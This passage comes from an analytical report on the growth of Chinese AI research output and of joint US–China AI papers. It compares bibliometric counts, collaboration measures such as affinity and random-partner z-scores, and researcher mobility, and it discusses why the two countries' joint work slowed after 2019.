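The expansion of doctoral education gave those universities more people to write papers. They awarded about 11,000 doctorates in 2000 and about 66,000 in 2020, and many required students to publish before graduating. This sixfold rise could explain much of the growth in papers, but not all of it, because China's AI output in Okamura's data grew at least twelvefold from the 1990s to the 2000s. Researchers must also have published more per person, moved into AI from other fields, or sent more of their work to venues the databases cover.

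Bonuses and promotions for publishing encouraged all of these. Universities usually tied these rewards to the Science Citation Index, so they explain growth in indexed journals better than growth at conferences. But China's share rose fastest after February 2020, when the government ordered an end to such rewards. Some universities may have been slow to comply, but bonuses are unlikely to have been driving growth by 2025.

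China's national AI plan came too late to explain most of the change. When the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in July 2017 that the country should lead the world in AI by 2030, China had already overtaken the United States in most of the series above. Ish and colleagues found no sign of a new period of competition between the two countries, but their data end in 2018, and new grants usually take several years to produce papers. In Hung's figures, China's share rose by 15 percentage points from 2020 to 2025, which better fits the expected timing of the plan's effects.

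Much of the growth just before 2020 was common to both countries. American output grew 2.75-fold between 2014 and 2019, during a worldwide boom in deep learning, although the United States had no national AI strategy until 2019. If Chinese output had grown at the American rate, its 2019 total would have been about a fifth lower. Policies specific to China can explain at most that fifth, unless Chinese output would have grown more slowly than American output without them.

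## How joint US–China papers grew and who writes them

American and Chinese researchers wrote about 10,000 AI papers together in 2020, more than any other pair of countries. In 1971 they almost certainly wrote none. Published counts of these joint papers differ greatly because they are based on different databases and definitions of AI, but this pair comes first in all of them.

### Counts of joint papers

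There is no direct count of joint papers for the 1970s and 1980s. Ish and colleagues at RAND found fewer than 100 Chinese AI papers a year until about 1990, so their data can't include more joint papers than that, and the true number was probably a handful.

Okamura's diagrams for each period connect each pair of countries with a band whose width is proportional to their joint papers. The AI diagram for 1971–1990 has no US–China band because China was outside the top ten. The band widens in the periods after 1991–2000. The bands aren't labeled with figures, so they show the direction of the trend but not its size.

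Counts of joint papers are available from 2000 onwards. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) found fewer than 1,000 a year in MAG before 2010, and a rise after that, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* uses CSET's collection of English-language papers and reports a fivefold increase between 2010 and 2021, to 9,660, which implies about 1,900 joint papers in 2010. The total number of English-language AI papers roughly doubled over the same years.

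CSET counted each pair of countries once per paper, however many authors each country had. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors therefore adds one to the count for each of three pairs. The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* puts the 2020 figure in this series above 10,000. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), a news article about the report, places the peak in 2019, while Tech Monitor read the same series as rising every year until 2021.

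The US National Science Foundation's count is far smaller. Its National Science Board found 13,631 joint articles in Scopus for 2003–2022, 1.4 times CSET's figure for 2021 alone. Most of the difference probably comes from the foundation's narrow definition of AI, which is based on Scopus's subject category. The foundation also counts only journal and conference articles, while 17% of CSET's AI papers in 2021 came from preprint servers and other repositories.

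A later tally from CSET data is also lower than the 2022 report would suggest. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (Jassem, 2025) reports more than 46,000 joint papers in the past decade, using figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's public data service. If the older series grew at a constant rate from 1,900 in 2010 to 10,000 in 2020, it would pass 46,000 in the seven years from 2015 to 2021. CSET has since changed its databases and classifier, which is the most likely reason for the smaller total.

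The observatory warns in *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* that its sources miss many Chinese-language publications, so joint papers look like a larger share of China's research than they are.

### Other partners

In 2021 the United States and China wrote 2.7 times as many AI papers together as the next pair, Britain and China.

| Pair of countries | Joint AI papers in 2021 |
|---|---|
| United States and China | 9,660 |
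| United Kingdom and China | 3,560 |
| United States and United Kingdom | 3,340 |
| China and Australia | 2,630 |
| United States and Germany | 2,440 |
| United States and Canada | 2,370 |
| United States and Australia | 2,160 |
| United States and France | 1,420 |

These figures come from Stanford HAI's report. Its news article credits the 3,560 papers to the United States and Britain, apparently by mistake.

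The ranking also holds in Scopus. The ten most productive pairs in the National Science Board's data all include the United States or China. The most productive pair with neither is Britain and Germany, with 2,166 articles over twenty years. China has other large partners in Asia. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled* counts over 10,000 joint papers by China and Singapore since 2010, which makes Singapore China's fifth-largest partner.

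*Global Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, Wang and Deng, 2020) appears to disagree. It analysed 38,224 Web of Science papers from 1985 to 2019 and named the United States, Britain, France and Spain as the leaders in international collaboration. But its network measures did not account for how many papers each pair of countries wrote together, so a country with many partners can rank above one that writes thousands of papers with a single partner.

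Joint papers are still a small part of AI research. In the Scopus data, they make up 10% of American articles and 5% of Chinese ones. The 9,660 joint papers published in 2021 were 2.9% of CSET's world total. The proportion was lower before 2010, when there were fewer than 1,000 joint papers a year. That would be less than 2% of American output in MAG, which averaged about 62,000 papers a year between 2000 and 2021.

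### Why China's collaboration rate is low

A country's international collaboration rate is the percentage of its papers with at least one foreign affiliation. For AI articles in Scopus from 2017 to 2022, Boothby and Schneider report rates of 61% for Britain, 40% for Germany, 37% for the United States, 25% for Japan, 17% for China and 10% for India. Okamura found a similar pattern in broader data from OpenAlex, with the United States at around 40% in 2021 and China well below it.

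AI is less international than most sciences. In all six countries the rate for AI was lower than the rate for science and engineering as a whole, and 42% of their AI articles had authors from only one institution, compared with 26% in all fields. In *Internationalizing AI*, Tang, Li and Ma (2021) found that only 15.7% of 1,294,644 multi-author AI papers and patents from 1950 to 2019 had authors in more than one country. Okamura suggests that AI researchers can often work without collaborators abroad, unlike particle physicists and astronomers, whose largest instruments are too expensive for any single country.

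Size, the usual explanation for China's low rate, can't explain the difference between China and the United States. AlShebli and colleagues counted 105,103 AI scientists in China and 94,363 in the United States, so the two had similar numbers of potential partners at home. Size could explain a difference between China and a small country such as Denmark, because a researcher in a large country can find most specialists at home, while one in Denmark often has to look abroad.

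Chinese researchers work with other institutions almost as often as American researchers do, but they work more often with partners in their own country. Based on Boothby and Schneider's figures for 2022, about 62% of Chinese AI articles and 69% of American ones came from more than one institution. Domestic collaborations produced 41% of China's AI articles in 2017–2022, the highest proportion of the six, compared with 25% to 30% in the United States.

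Several factors probably lead Chinese researchers to choose domestic partners. American universities recruit a large share of their doctoral students and staff from abroad, who bring foreign contacts with them, whereas Chinese universities recruit mostly at home. Chinese teams, unlike American ones, also face the extra work of writing in English. Okamura leaves open whether Chinese institutions' policies matter as well.

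The glut of conferences in Scopus around 2009 may partly explain why China's rate was only 7% at the time. If the extra papers were mostly domestic, they lowered the rate without reducing the number of joint papers. Some of the rise to 23% by 2015 would then reflect the end of the glut.

China published more articles with a foreign partner than the United States in 2022 (about 6,800 compared with about 4,900), although they made up a smaller share of its total (16% compared with 39%). If a third of American articles and a sixth of Chinese ones in 2003–2022 had a foreign partner, each country took part in about 30% of the other's international papers.

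### How joint papers come about

Tang and colleagues found that countries collaborate less in AI the further apart they are geographically, in income per person and in academic output. The United States and China are about 11,000 kilometres apart and had very different incomes per person throughout the period, which should have kept the number of joint papers down. However, a large group of people had studied or worked in both countries.

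Many of these ties begin in doctoral training. When a Chinese doctoral student at an American university writes a paper with their supervisor, it counts as joint only if it also has a coauthor in China, such as the student's former teacher or a classmate who stayed. Many doctoral students at Chinese universities also spend six months to two years in an American laboratory, often on a Chinese government scholarship. They keep their home affiliation, so any paper they write with their hosts counts as joint.

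Researchers who return to China write the next group of joint papers. A new professor in Beijing often has unfinished work with an American supervisor, and the resulting papers list both addresses. The professor may later send students to the same laboratory, which starts the process again. Stanford HAI attributes the growth in joint papers partly to the close ties between Chinese researchers trained in the United States and their American colleagues, and partly to the large amount of AI research in both countries.

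Some researchers hold posts in both countries at once. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, treat these researchers as links through which knowledge can pass. If a researcher lists American and Chinese universities in one year and again in the next, Kitajima and Okamura record a flow in both directions. If the researcher lists only the Chinese university in the second year, they record a flow only from the United States to China. The measure covers all fields and does not account for how much the researcher did in either country.

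Company laboratories bring researchers from the two countries together inside one organisation. Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, took in many interns and doctoral students from Chinese universities and worked with Microsoft's researchers in the United States.

Four researchers at the laboratory wrote the 2015 paper on residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical, and gave their affiliation as "Microsoft Research" without a city. Databases may count the paper, one of the most cited in AI, as Chinese or American depending on how they match that name.

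Companies probably write a minority of joint papers. In Stanford HAI's data for 2021, they produced 9.8% of American AI publications and 3.9% of Chinese ones, while universities and other educational institutions produced 58% and 60%. Company laboratories may matter more than these shares suggest, because their former interns and employees later worked at universities and companies in both countries.

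### What researchers do after they move

AlShebli and colleagues measured how much of this collaboration involves people who moved. From 5.4 million papers that MAG labelled as AI, published from 2000 to 2021, they identified 362,929 AI scientists, meaning people with at least three papers, most of them about AI. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who by convention runs the laboratory. That convention holds in much of machine learning but not in theoretical computer science, where authors are often listed alphabetically.

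A scientist counts as having moved if they published AI papers with an affiliation in one country and then began to publish with an affiliation in another. The measure leaves out two large groups: people with simultaneous posts in both countries, and people who moved before publishing anything. The second group includes most Chinese graduates who go straight from a bachelor's degree to an American doctorate.

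China was the largest source of AI scientists moving to the United States, and the United States was the largest source of those moving to China. Both flows grew over the two decades. A program that predicts ancestry from names classified 98.8% of those moving to the United States and 96.0% of those moving to China as Asian. Many of those moving to China were therefore probably returning home, although the category covers all of Asia and doesn't show who had lived in China before.

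Scientists who moved from the United States to China were more experienced, productive and highly cited than those who moved from China to the United States. This would make sense if many of those who moved to the United States were young researchers with only a paper or two. Of the scientists who moved to the United States, 37% joined one of the top 100 institutions, compared with 20% of those who moved to China.

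AlShebli and colleagues tested whether movers kept working with the country they had left by comparing each group with scientists in the same country who had not made the move. They used coarsened exact matching, which sorted the scientists into bands by career length, papers published in the year of the move and citations received by then, and compared only those in the same bands. The percentages below are the share of a scientist's later papers that had a co-author in the other country.

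| Scientists now based in | Moved from the other country | Did not move from it | Movers, just after the move | Movers, ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54.45% | 2.78% | 57% | About 36% |
| United States | 42.21% | 1.46% | 45% | 51% |

Unfinished projects alone cannot explain so large a gap. Papers already under way would raise the rate for two or three years after a move, which fits some of the decline among scientists in China. But those scientists still wrote over a third of their papers with American co-authors a decade later. The rate rose among scientists in the United States, perhaps because those who became professors could take on visitors and students from Chinese universities. Scientists with strong ties to China may also have been more likely to remain active for ten years, which would raise the rate.

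MAG does not record where people were born, so Chinese researchers who came to the United States before their first paper, for example as doctoral students, must be in the comparison group that "did not move". That group wrote only 1.46% of its papers with Chinese co-authors. If one in ten of its members had come from China in this way and wrote all of those joint papers, about 15% of their own papers would have Chinese co-authors. This is well below the 42% for people who had already published in China, so working relationships seem to matter much more than shared origin.

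This doesn't prove that moving causes collaboration, because the matching makes the two groups similar in experience and output but not in earlier contacts. A scientist who already has friends in Beijing is more likely to take a job there, and would probably have written some papers with them from California anyway.

### Whether joint papers have more impact

The title of the AlShebli study states its best-known result, that the two countries do more influential AI research together. The study measures a paper's impact by its citations within two years. American-led papers averaged 5.4 such citations over the period, and Chinese-led papers averaged 2.3.

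Comparing joint papers directly with all others would be misleading, because joint papers have more authors, tend to be more recent and, when the lead is Chinese, come more often from a top institution. Each of these traits is associated with more citations. AlShebli and colleagues therefore matched every joint paper with papers that had the same year, number of authors and last-author institution, but no partner from the other country. For example, they would compare a Tsinghua-led paper from 2016 with four authors, one of them at Stanford, with four-author Tsinghua-led papers from 2016 that had no American author.

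Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations than matched papers throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author was associated with no difference in citations in the first decade, but with significantly more citations in the last five years.

Better researchers may find foreign partners more easily. The matching only partly accounts for this, since a department can contain both a famous professor and an obscure one. AlShebli and colleagues therefore also compared papers with the same last author. This gave them fewer cases, so they had to allow publication dates up to two years apart and treat all teams of five or more as the same size. The advantage remained, especially in recent years, so it does not come only from eminent last authors collaborating more.

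However, the same professor doesn't choose partners at random, and may take a more promising project to a colleague abroad. A Chinese professor's paper with a well-known American researcher will also probably attract more citations than one with a local student, because of who the co-author is. To show that the foreign partner matters, the study would have had to compare foreign co-authors with equally accomplished ones at home, but it did not match co-authors by their record.

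A joint paper also has a home audience in each country. Researchers tend to cite people they know, many of whom are in their own country. AlShebli and colleagues tested this by ignoring American citations to American-led papers and Chinese citations to Chinese-led papers, and the pattern held. But this removes only one of the two audiences, since an American-led paper with a co-author in Shanghai keeps all its citations from China, where the co-author is best known. The advantage for American-led papers appeared when China was producing a growing number of papers that could cite them, which fits the idea that Chinese citations mattered. Ignoring citations from both countries would be a better test.

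The CNKI articles in MAG may distort the comparison for Chinese-led work before about 2012. Articles in Chinese attract few citations from abroad, so any that were matched with joint papers would have made the joint papers look better. The effect is probably limited, because many CNKI records list only one author and so could not be matched with joint papers, which have at least two.

Other checks make a measurement quirk unlikely. The result held under a wider definition of AI that included computer vision and language processing, when citations were counted over five years, and when the partner had to be the first author, who usually does most of the work. The effect was also larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, including databases and computer security. By contrast, earlier studies of other sciences had found that both countries' domestic collaborations received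 more citations than their international ones.

Joint papers also made up a larger share of papers at five leading AI conferences than of AI papers overall. AlShebli and colleagues treat this as further support because reviewers at these conferences don't see authors' names. But authors often post their papers online under their own names before the review ends. The conference comparison also doesn't match papers by institution and team size, so the result may partly reflect the stronger institutions behind joint papers.

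Joint papers appear to be cited more than similar papers from the same laboratories, but an unknown part of the difference probably comes from who collaborates and on what topics. To isolate the effect of collaboration itself, researchers would need an event that made collaboration easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

The same caution applies to the study's comparison of partner countries. American-led papers had the most impact when the partner was Chinese, while Chinese-led papers had more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with American partners. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States might therefore lose more than China if the two countries stopped collaborating, but they call the analysis exploratory. If American researchers work with China mainly on their strongest projects, they could take some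 of those projects to other partners and lose less than one would expect from the citations.

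## Whether the two countries drew closer

Both countries were publishing more papers of every kind, so the growth in joint papers does not show that American and Chinese AI researchers drew closer. If both countries doubled their output and laboratories kept the same collaboration habits, joint papers would double too. In the AI Index's Scopus data, American AI output grew by about 22% a year between 2014 and 2019 and Chinese output by about 28%, so joint papers had to grow by roughly a quarter a year to keep pace with the two countries' output.

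*Network structure of scientific collaborations between China and the EU member states* describes two main ways analysts correct for this. One is to divide the number of joint papers by some measure of the two countries' output. The other is to compare it with the number expected if researchers chose partners at random. For American and Chinese AI research, the two methods have given opposite answers.

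### Affinity and distance

Okamura divides joint papers by all papers from either country and calls the result affinity:

A = n(US,CN) / [n(US) + n(CN) − n(US,CN)]

Here n(US) and n(CN) are the numbers of papers with an American and a Chinese affiliation, and n(US,CN) is the number with both. Subtracting n(US,CN) keeps joint papers from being counted twice. This measure, called the Jaccard index in statistics, is 0 if two countries share no papers and 1 if they share all of them. Real values are low. The National Science Board's Scopus counts for 2003–2022 (133,601 American AI articles, 274,096 Chinese ones and 13,631 joint ones) give an affinity of 3.5%.

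Okamura's distance between two countries is 1 − A, which is 0.965 for the US and China. Okamura chose it because it obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third point, and used it to sort countries into clusters. The rule constrains little when countries are this far apart. If the US–China and China–Japan distances are both 0.97, it requires only that the US–Japan distance be at most 1.94, and no distance can exceed 1.

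More importantly, affinity depends on the two countries' relative output. If the United States publishes 100,000 papers and China 10,000, affinity cannot exceed 10%, even if every Chinese paper has an American co-author. This limit rises as the two countries' paper counts become more equal.

Suppose that 2% of those Chinese papers have an American co-author, which makes 200 joint papers and an affinity of 0.18%. If both countries then grow to 150,000 papers each and the Chinese proportion stays at 2%, joint papers rise to 3,000 and affinity to 1.0%. Affinity is then more than five times as high, although Chinese researchers work with Americans no more often than before. American researchers, however, now work with Chinese researchers on 2% of their papers, up from 0.2%.

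The main alternative, Salton's cosine, divides the number of joint papers by the square root of n(US) × n(CN). In this example it rises about threefold, from 0.63% to 2.0%. *On the Normalization and Visualization of Author Co-Citation Data* (2009) describes the long debate over which measure is better as inconclusive. The two measures will often show a trend in the same direction, but the size of a rise in "closeness" depends on which one the analyst picks.

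### The rise in affinity and the turn in 2019

US–China affinity (A) rose over about two decades in all 15 fields Okamura plotted, including AI. In recent years it was highest in condensed matter and particle physics and lowest in aerospace, nuclear and marine engineering. The chart uses a logarithmic scale, ln(A/0.001), so a doubling from 0.5% to 1% looks the same as one from 2% to 4%.

For comparison, Okamura plotted the United States and Japan in the same way. Their joint papers increased too, but their affinity hardly changed in any field. Okamura concludes that the US–China relationship really was deepening while the US–Japan one was not.

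Part of the contrast between China and Japan reflects relative size, since China's AI output was catching up with American output while Japan's was falling behind. In Hung's series, Japan's output fell from about 32% of American output in 2000 to 19% in 2020. If a constant proportion of Japanese papers had had an American partner, affinity should have dropped by about a third. It stayed level, so Japanese AI researchers were probably working with Americans on a growing proportion of their papers.

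Kitajima and Okamura calculated the same distance for every pair among the United States, China, Britain, Japan and the 27 EU countries as a group. They used 19 broad subjects, of which computer science is the closest to AI. The United States, Britain and the EU were the closest to one another throughout, and the distances between them shrank at a nearly steady pace. China started much further from all the others. Its distance from the United States fell rapidly after 2000, most steeply in the early 2010s.

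That steep fall came as CNKI's mostly domestic papers disappeared from OpenAlex, which shrank the Chinese total and so raised affinity. If CNKI supplied 60% of China's AI papers in 2010, removing those papers from Hung's figures for that year would raise US–China affinity by about 65% without any new collaboration.

But the missing papers can't account for the whole rise. In CSET's English-language data, joint AI papers increased fivefold between 2010 and 2021, while the world total doubled. Affinity would have stayed level only if the two countries' combined share of that total had grown 2.5-fold.

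Okamura found that affinity began to fall around 2019 in most fields. Kitajima and Okamura found that the US–China distance stopped shrinking in the same year and then widened or held steady, especially in the natural sciences. No other pair in their study showed this reversal. In a 2024 conference paper on US–China co-authorship in OpenAlex, Kitajima and Hitoshi Koshiba extended the series for the natural sciences. The distance grew every year until 2022 and shrank slightly in 2023, though they warn that records for the latest years may be incomplete.

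Okamura does not say whether AI was among the fields in which affinity began to fall, but other data suggest that it was. By most readings of CSET's series, joint AI papers peaked in 2019 or 2020 while both countries' total output kept growing, a combination that must lower affinity. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that joint AI papers rose slightly while US–China collaboration in science as a whole was declining, but affinity can fall even when joint papers rise slightly. If joint papers grow by 2% in a year and the two countries' combined output grows by 10%, affinity drops by about 7%.

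Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar date for AI from a different database. In their study of 1.4 million Web of Science publications, international collaboration in AI peaked between 2017 and 2021, and a period of "strategic bifurcation" followed.

### Authors who change affiliation

Kitajima and Okamura checked their distances against the "knowledge flow" measure, which follows authors' affiliations from one year to the next. They counted the authors who linked each pair of the five parties in each direction, then divided by the total for all pairs. The flows from the United States to China and from China to the United States each rose from less than 20% of the total in 2001 to more than 30% in 2018, when together they made up over 60% of the recorded movement among the five.

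After 2018 the flow from China to the United States fell. The flow from the United States to China rose in 2019, fell in 2020 and rose again in 2021. Kitajima and Koshiba repeated the analysis with data retrieved three months later and found that the flow to China peaked in 2018 and the flow to the United States in 2019. The measure is evidently too sensitive to small changes in the data to show which flow began to fall first.

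One reason is the small sample. OpenAlex's interface limited the analysis to the 199 authors with the most papers in each field and year. These researchers are unusual, and some may be several people with the same name whom OpenAlex merged into one record. Such a record will show many papers and often affiliations in several countries.

Kitajima and Okamura argue that the agreement between the two measures makes their findings more reliable. It provides some support, but only a limited amount, because both measures come from the same database and are affected by the same people. For example, both fall when an author with posts in both countries gives up one of them.

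### A comparison with random partners

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the years before 2019, finding that the United States and China have been moving apart in AI since 2000. It uses 1,992,760 papers from 1990–2021 in OpenAlex's AI subfield, all with a known country.

For each year, the researchers built a network in which every joint paper adds one link between two countries. They then measured the strength of each tie relative to the countries' total collaborations. In 2021, for example, Italy had 198 joint AI papers with France, which made up 5% of its collaborations. Tunisia had only 52, but they made up 15% of its collaborations, so France was a more important partner for Tunisia.

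The random-partner model turns this idea into an expected number of joint papers for every pair. It generates networks in which each country keeps, on average, its total number of links and its number of partner countries, and everything else is as random as those conditions allow. Gallo and colleagues produced 500 such networks for each year and took the average number of links between two countries as the expected value. The z-score expresses the difference between the real and expected numbers in standard deviations, a measure of how much the random networks vary:

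z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

By the researchers' count, the United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has risen steadily. But the expected number of joint papers was higher and grew faster, so the pair's z-score fell between 2000 and 2021.

Gallo and colleagues describe the expected number as what the two countries' research output would predict, but the model uses only international links, so a paper written entirely in Shanghai has no effect on it. The loss of domestic CNKI papers, which distorts affinity, therefore hardly affects the result. However, the measure also cannot detect a country's shift towards domestic research if the country divides its remaining foreign work among partners in the same proportions.

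### How both findings can be true

A simplified version of the model shows how affinity can rise while joint papers fall behind the expected number. It cuts every international link in half and joins the loose ends at random. The expected number of US–China links is the number of American ends times the number of Chinese ends, divided by the total number of ends worldwide. The figures below are invented.

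| | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| US papers | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Chinese papers | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| Joint papers | 200 | 4,500 |
| Affinity | 0.18% | 1.5% |
| US international links | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Chinese international links | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Link ends worldwide | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected joint papers | 167 | 5,333 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.20 | 0.84 |

American researchers work with China far more than they used to, but less than China's share of international research would suggest. Affinity rises more than eightfold between the early and late dates, yet joint papers go from 20% above expectation to 16% below it. This is because China's share of American links rises from 2% to 11%, while its share of the world's link ends rises faster, from 1.7% to 13%.

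Affinity measures how much of their research the two countries do together, so it is the figure for a policymaker who wants to know how much work a break in relations would disturb. The observed-to-expected comparison measures preference, or whether researchers who collaborate abroad choose the other country more or less often than expected from its size as a partner. The two countries could draw closer by either measure without doing so by the other.

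### Why the z-score needs care

A z-score depends on how much the random networks vary as well as on the size of the shortfall. If the model shuffles link ends one by one, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number. The z-score is then about +2.6 for the early date and −11.4 for the late one. If every figure for the late date were four times as large, observed divided by expected would still be 0.84, but the z-score would double to −22.8. In a fast-growing field, a constant percentage shortfall therefore becomes more statistically significant every year just because there are more papers.

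The main model in the study by Gallo and colleagues avoids this problem because its networks vary much more. Under its formula, a heavy link's standard deviation is about as large as its expected number. The z-score is then close to observed divided by expected, minus 1, which gives +0.20 and −0.16 in the example regardless of volume. The decline they report is therefore a decline in the ratio of observed to expected, not just a result of the field's growth.

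However, a z-score of this kind cannot fall much below −1, even if two large countries write no papers together, so no shortfall between them can reach two standard deviations, the usual threshold for significance. Gallo and colleagues recognise that the wide variation lowers their scores. When they removed the part due to fluctuations in each country's total, the US–China divergence became stronger.

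The threshold is also very demanding for two large countries. Gallo and colleagues count a tie as significant if its average z-score for 2017–2021 is above 2, which for a heavy link means about three times the expected number. The United States has 46 such ties and China has 17, but they do not have one with each other. To qualify at the late date in the table, they would need 16,000 joint papers, or 40% of each country's international links. Two countries with partners all over the world are very unlikely to depend that much on each other, though a small country can easily depend that much on one large partner.

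### What the model expects of large countries

The full model also predicts more joint papers between large countries than the simple calculation does. It gives each country a value *y* that rises with its number of links, and the expected number of joint papers for a heavy link is about 1 / (1 − *y*₁ × *y*₂). Two countries with values of 0.99 should have about 50 joint papers. If one country's value rises to 0.999, the expected number rises to 91, an increase of 81%. If the other country's value then rises to 0.999 too, a second 81% increase would give about 165 joint papers, but the model gives 500.

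This property may explain a good part of the US–China shortfall, because the two countries are the largest in the network and both were growing. It would also explain why the pattern is so common. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the leading producers of AI papers are diverging from one another, including the largest countries within the EU. Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other. Political rivalry doesn't plausibly explain the lack of such ties between France and Germany, so it need not explain the US–China shortfall either.

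The timing supports the same conclusion, since the decline began around 2000, long before relations between the two governments soured. Gallo and colleagues write that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, which suggests a choice, but the model cannot show that there was one.

They also tested the result with a different procedure, which repeatedly swaps the partners of two links while keeping each country's total unchanged. The United States and China still diverged. This check is weakest for the US–China pair, because the procedure rarely accepts a swap between two heavy links, and shuffling them properly would take an impractical number of attempts. If the US–China link stayed partly unshuffled, the expected number would be too close to the real one and the test would understate the gap.

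The findings on other countries are less stable. In every version of the model, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both in the main version, but no country did in the swapping test.

### Simpler ratios for science as a whole

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) publishes a plain observed-to-expected ratio for all fields in Scopus. In 2022, 24.2% of American international articles had a Chinese co-author, and China took part in about 24% of all international articles, so the ratio was 1.00. NCSES's *Publications Output* gives a ratio of 0.84 for 2003. Over the same period, the US–Japan ratio rose only from 0.92 to 0.97. NCSES divides by international articles instead of link ends, so the trends in its ratios can be compared with those in the table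 above, but the levels cannot.

Marginson's *‘All things are in flux’* (2021) reports a US–China ratio of 1.17 for 2018, taken from an earlier edition of the same statistics. Combining editions is risky because Scopus revises its records. Taken at face value, the three figures show the two countries growing closer until about 2018 and then moving apart, much as Okamura's affinity does. China's ratio with Japan, by contrast, fell from 1.51 in 2006 to 1.01 in 2018.

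So a comparison with random partners doesn't always show the United States and China moving apart. The decline that Gallo and colleagues found could be specific to AI, or it could result from the OpenAlex data or the way their model treats large countries. The evidence that the two countries' AI research became more intertwined until about 2019 is stronger than the evidence that their researchers became less inclined to work together.

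The best test would be a plain ratio for AI, calculated for each year. NCSES's *AI index of collaboration, by region, country, or economy pairs* (2023) applies the formula to AI articles in Scopus, but it combines the years 2003 to 2022 into one figure for each pair, which hides any change over time.

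## What happened to joint work after 2019

The number of joint US–China AI papers grew quickly in the 2010s and much more slowly after 2019. Editions of the AI Index differ on whether it fell in 2021.

### The conflicting counts for 2021

In March 2022, Stanford HAI reported 9,660 joint papers for 2021, which the South China Morning Post described as a decline from more than 10,000 the year before. But Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* put the 2021 figure at 10,470, up 2.1% from 2020, which implies about 10,250 that year. ETO's Country Activity Tracker showed a rise of about 3%. All of these figures come from CSET's data, so they cannot conflict because of different databases.

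The most likely cause is that many records for 2021 arrived late. A footnote in the 2022 edition says that its publication total for 2021 might be too low for this reason. According to the 2023 edition, databases sometimes need until the middle of a year to capture the previous year's papers, and its data again end at 2021 rather than 2022. The 2022 edition showed incomplete data for 2021 alongside data for 2020 that had had an extra year to be filled in.

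The 2023 edition also added Chinese-language papers, which could have raised the count, but the revisions for other pairs of countries suggest that the addition was not the main cause.

| Pair of countries | Joint AI papers in 2021, 2022 edition | Same year, 2023 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 9,660 | 10,470 | +8% |
| United Kingdom and China | 3,560 | 4,130 | +16% |
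| China and Australia | 2,630 | 2,800 | +6% |
| United States and United Kingdom | 3,340 | 4,040 | +21% |
| United States and Germany | 2,440 | 3,420 | +40% |
| United States and Australia | 2,160 | 2,610 | +21% |
| United States and France | 1,420 | 1,830 | +29% |

The number of joint papers by American and German researchers rose by 40%, although they rarely publish together in Chinese. The combined count rose by 27% for the four country pairs without China and by 10% for the three with China. Records added late fit this pattern much better than the addition of Chinese-language papers does, although changes to CSET's classifier may have contributed.

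Researchers in the two countries wrote about 10,000 joint AI papers in each of 2020 and 2021, and the number probably rose by 2% or 3% between those years. A rise of 2.1% is only about 215 papers, so another revision could easily change its size. A revision is less likely to turn it into a fall, because late records mostly add to the most recent year. Stanford HAI says the rise was the smallest annual percentage increase since 2010, so the revised series does not peak in 2019 or 2020.

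Growth had nevertheless slowed sharply. Joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, growing by an average of about 13% a year. The 2021 increase was also smaller than the growth of the field. AI journal papers worldwide rose by about 38,000 that year, or 14.8%. Conference papers fell by 22,000 at most, so total output grew by at least 3% unless other types of publication shrank. Joint papers therefore probably made up a slightly smaller share of AI research in 2021 than in 2020.

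Joint work did worse in other sciences than in AI. ETO cites a Japanese government analysis of Clarivate data in which joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers in general rose by 7%. That count may also have missed papers that were recorded late, but their absence would have lowered both figures.

### Evidence from 2022 to 2025

The longest series comes from the Web of Science study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which runs to 2025. They describe a network with a single centre led by Western countries (2000–2009), China's rise to form a second centre (2010–2016), the peak of 2017–2021, and a phase of "strategic bifurcation" beginning in 2022.

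Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint publications has been declining. A 2019 peak in share would be compatible with CSET's slightly higher count for 2021. The 2022 boundary is also less precise than it looks, because collaboration can change gradually from one phase to the next.

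*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers published between 1990 and 2021 in AI journals and selected conferences. The share of American papers with a Chinese partner rose, while the share of Chinese papers with an American partner slipped from 2017. Both shares count the same joint papers but divide them by different totals. If both trends held after 2017, joint papers were growing faster than American output but more slowly than Chinese output.

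Li and colleagues found that the international collaboration rate in the most prestigious machine-learning research fell in 2020–2024, and they linked the fall to fewer US–China papers. Their data end in mid-2024. Their machine-learning papers come from only three conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), so the fall may not extend to computer vision or to the thousands of applied papers in journals.

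WIRED counted joint papers at NeurIPS, one of those three conferences, and found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 2.98% to 2.67%, which The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports as about 3%. At the 2024 share, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than WIRED found. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so these counts are not evidence of either a recovery or a further decline.

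WIRED's joint share for NeurIPS in 2025 is similar to the 2.9% that CSET's figures give for AI as a whole in 2021. That level is more surprising than the change, because AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers made up a larger share at leading conferences than in the whole field. Joint work at the top of the field may have shrunk, or WIRED may have missed some affiliations or treated Hong Kong or company laboratories differently.

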